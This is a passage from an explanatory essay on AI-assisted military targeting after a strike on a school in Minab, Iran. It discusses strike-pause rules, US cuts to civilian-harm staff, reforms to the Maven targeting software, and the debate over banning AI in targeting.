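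Markets have an advantage here because everyone can see the price of a share. A military would have to decide whether a report of a destroyed school was credible, perhaps within hours and against the wishes of commanders who wanted to continue. If commanders made that decision themselves, they could prevent the pause. A fixed list of triggers, such as two independent reports or a photograph that matches the coordinates of a recent strike, would be harder to evade.

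The number of strikes a pause delays depends on which targets it covers. At the average rate in Iran, stopping all strikes for a day would delay about 340. If half of those were against fixed buildings, pausing only that half would delay 170 and leave the military free to hit missile launchers. After Minab, the narrower pause would have covered the targets most likely to share the school's problem, but it would have helped only if someone had used the day to recheck them.

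Opponents could exploit a pause they can predict. If they knew that a report of a bombed school would stop strikes for 24 hours, they could invent one, or use the pause after a real one to move equipment out of threatened buildings. Keeping the pause's exact triggers and length secret would reduce this risk, as would switching to slower, fuller review instead of stopping strikes completely. But if these details were secret, outsiders could not tell whether the military had followed the rule.

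### The US programme and its cuts

The Pentagon used to have staff for some of this work. In 2022 it adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul and a New York Times series on deaths from US air strikes. ProPublica reports that about 200 people worked on it. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, puts the number hired at about 166.

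Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to update the no-strike list. Afterwards, they assessed reports of harm and passed on the lessons. Some acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes. The whole effort had an estimated budget of about $80 million.

Defense One reports that in early 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two rejected all three options. CENTCOM wanted to keep its whole team and warned that losing it would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth eliminated most of the programme anyway.

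| Staff | Before the cuts | Afterwards | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time | Defense One, August 2026 |
| CENTCOM | 16 | 1 | Defense One, August 2026 |
| CENTCOM | 10 | 1, then "a handful" more for the Iran war | ProPublica, March 2026 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | The Intercept, July 2026 |

The last row, on the programme's training and research centre, comes from *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The two accounts of CENTCOM differ on the original team's size, perhaps because they count different posts, but both report that it was cut to one person. CENTCOM had said the team needed at least nine people to function.

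If a thorough check takes four hours, 16 people working 12-hour days could examine 1,000 sites in about three weeks, while one person would need 11 months. This rough calculation overstates the team's role, because it never had the job of checking every target. But one adviser clearly could not have prepared a picture of civilian life in a country the size of Iran.

No one knows whether the full programme would have prevented the Minab strike. Former staff say they would have begun checking the no-strike list months before the war. They know the work well but also have reason to think highly of it. Civilian-harm specialists reportedly did not assess the site before the strike, which partly supports the former staff's view. However, a specialist working from the same outdated record could still have missed the school.

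None of the 11 commanders whom Hegseth polled chose to abolish the programme or shrink it to an office in Washington, although critics argued that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders. The critics also argued that the law and existing procedures already protected civilians, and the Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant.

According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Hegseth never announced a decision to close the programme, but officials effectively shut parts of it down and ended funding. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) examined the programme. (DoW stands for Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Representative Jason Crow, Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues quote the report at length in a letter to Hegseth (Crow and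 Warren (2026)). The inspector general rated all 11 of the plan's objectives "at risk", after earlier counting seven as mostly complete. The Pentagon no longer had all the people and tools it needed to comply with its own civilian-harm policy, a policy that federal law requires it to have.

Turse reports that the centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help nine people sort through reports faster, but it cannot supply records that nobody has kept. Two defence officials also said the centre's staff were not allowed to investigate major incidents such as Minab.

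The Pentagon may partly restore the programme. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed bringing it back with 70 full-time staff, about 35 percent of its former size. Commanders supported him, but the plan was still only a proposal in late August. In September, western governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, and the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

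### Changes since Minab

The most detailed public account of reforms comes from The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg. It reports that the updated Maven can help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. It also reports that the military has added more public information to its targeting process, and that staff must follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

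These changes address the right failures. Public information gives reviewers a source outside the official databases, and a fresh review could catch an outdated label. But it is unclear from the account whether an old record now blocks a strike or only produces another warning, and the account includes no test results. Some defence officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still feared deadly errors from old intelligence. People also still have to correct the databases.

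A House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and the choice of weapons. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a Senate provision that would guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. Both were proposals in June. Neither is the kind of stop rule Hudson wants, and the Senate provision might have changed little at Minab, where a person apparently made the final decision.

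### When waiting costs lives

All these safeguards take time, and people can die because of the delay. David Deptula, a retired US general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that early in the war in Afghanistan, the four-star general in charge of CENTCOM had to personally approve every bomb before an aircraft could drop it. Having a single approver for a whole country is an extreme form of the cap on approvals, and it caused the United States to miss its chance to kill Mullah Omar.

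Another retired general, Houston Cantwell, recalled the opposite choice. In 2010 he was escorting an Army convoy in an F-16 when gunmen in an Afghan town opened fire on it from four directions. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed the buildings, but they held back because people lived nearby. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Cantwell was able to wait because he could see that no vehicles were exploding. If they had been, soldiers might have died because of the 15-minute delay.

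The two cases suggest that safeguards should depend on what happens if the military waits. A convoy under fire justifies a quick decision with little paperwork, but a naval base that planners have known about for years does not. Staff under pressure may label too many targets urgent, so someone outside the unit should compare those labels with what happened afterwards.

Slower review does not necessarily make a military less effective. Crootof cites research on special operations in which the share of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. Other factors, such as better intelligence, could have improved both, but the finding suggests that making civilians safer does not always make missions less successful.

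### More software, or none

Another objection is that people are the weak part of the system and software would be a better check. This has some merit. Expiry dates and searches of public maps are automatic, and a program applies them as strictly to the thousandth target as to the first. CNA concluded that AI could help with all 12 causes of civilian harm it had identified. It suggested, for example, software that recognises a red cross or red crescent, which crews can miss because modern sensors often work in infrared and do not show colours.

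This is a good reason to build checking software, but it doesn't show that the software already works. Shabibi found no sign that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm, and a new program that consults the old database will repeat its mistakes. Militaries could settle part of the argument by testing human reviewers, a checking program and both together on the same list, with outdated labels planted in it. If the program catches more of these labels than the reviewers do, it should be able to block a target until a person has looked again, though there is much less reason to let it approve one.

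In June 2026 more than 200 civil society groups and advocates called on militaries to stop using AI for targeting altogether, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards*. They argued that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the deaths that accelerated targeting causes and may just rubber-stamp them. They also asked technology companies to withdraw decision support systems for targeting and to refuse contracts with agencies that violate international law. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

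Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) takes a narrower position. It calls for Congress to examine AI's role in choosing targets, and says militaries should not base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. This second recommendation would forbid a strike that nobody reviewed, but because of the word "solely", it could still allow one that somebody reviewed in 20 seconds.

Crootof thinks that blaming the technology would be a mistake and that the Pentagon should redesign the whole process of choosing targets. The Belgrade embassy bombing supports this view, since a ban on AI would not have corrected the CIA's maps. A ban would also remove software that looks for schools, unless it distinguished that from software that looks for targets, and the same program often does both.

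The best argument for a ban is that safeguards are easy to abandon. The US programme took years to build and lost almost nine-tenths of its staff in about a year, while the military kept Maven and used it for nearly every strike in Iran. A government that promises careful review can cut the reviewers once a war begins, and the software will keep producing targets at the same rate. A ban would at least limit that rate, although outsiders would find compliance very hard to verify, because a target proposed by software looks the same from the ground as one found by an analyst.
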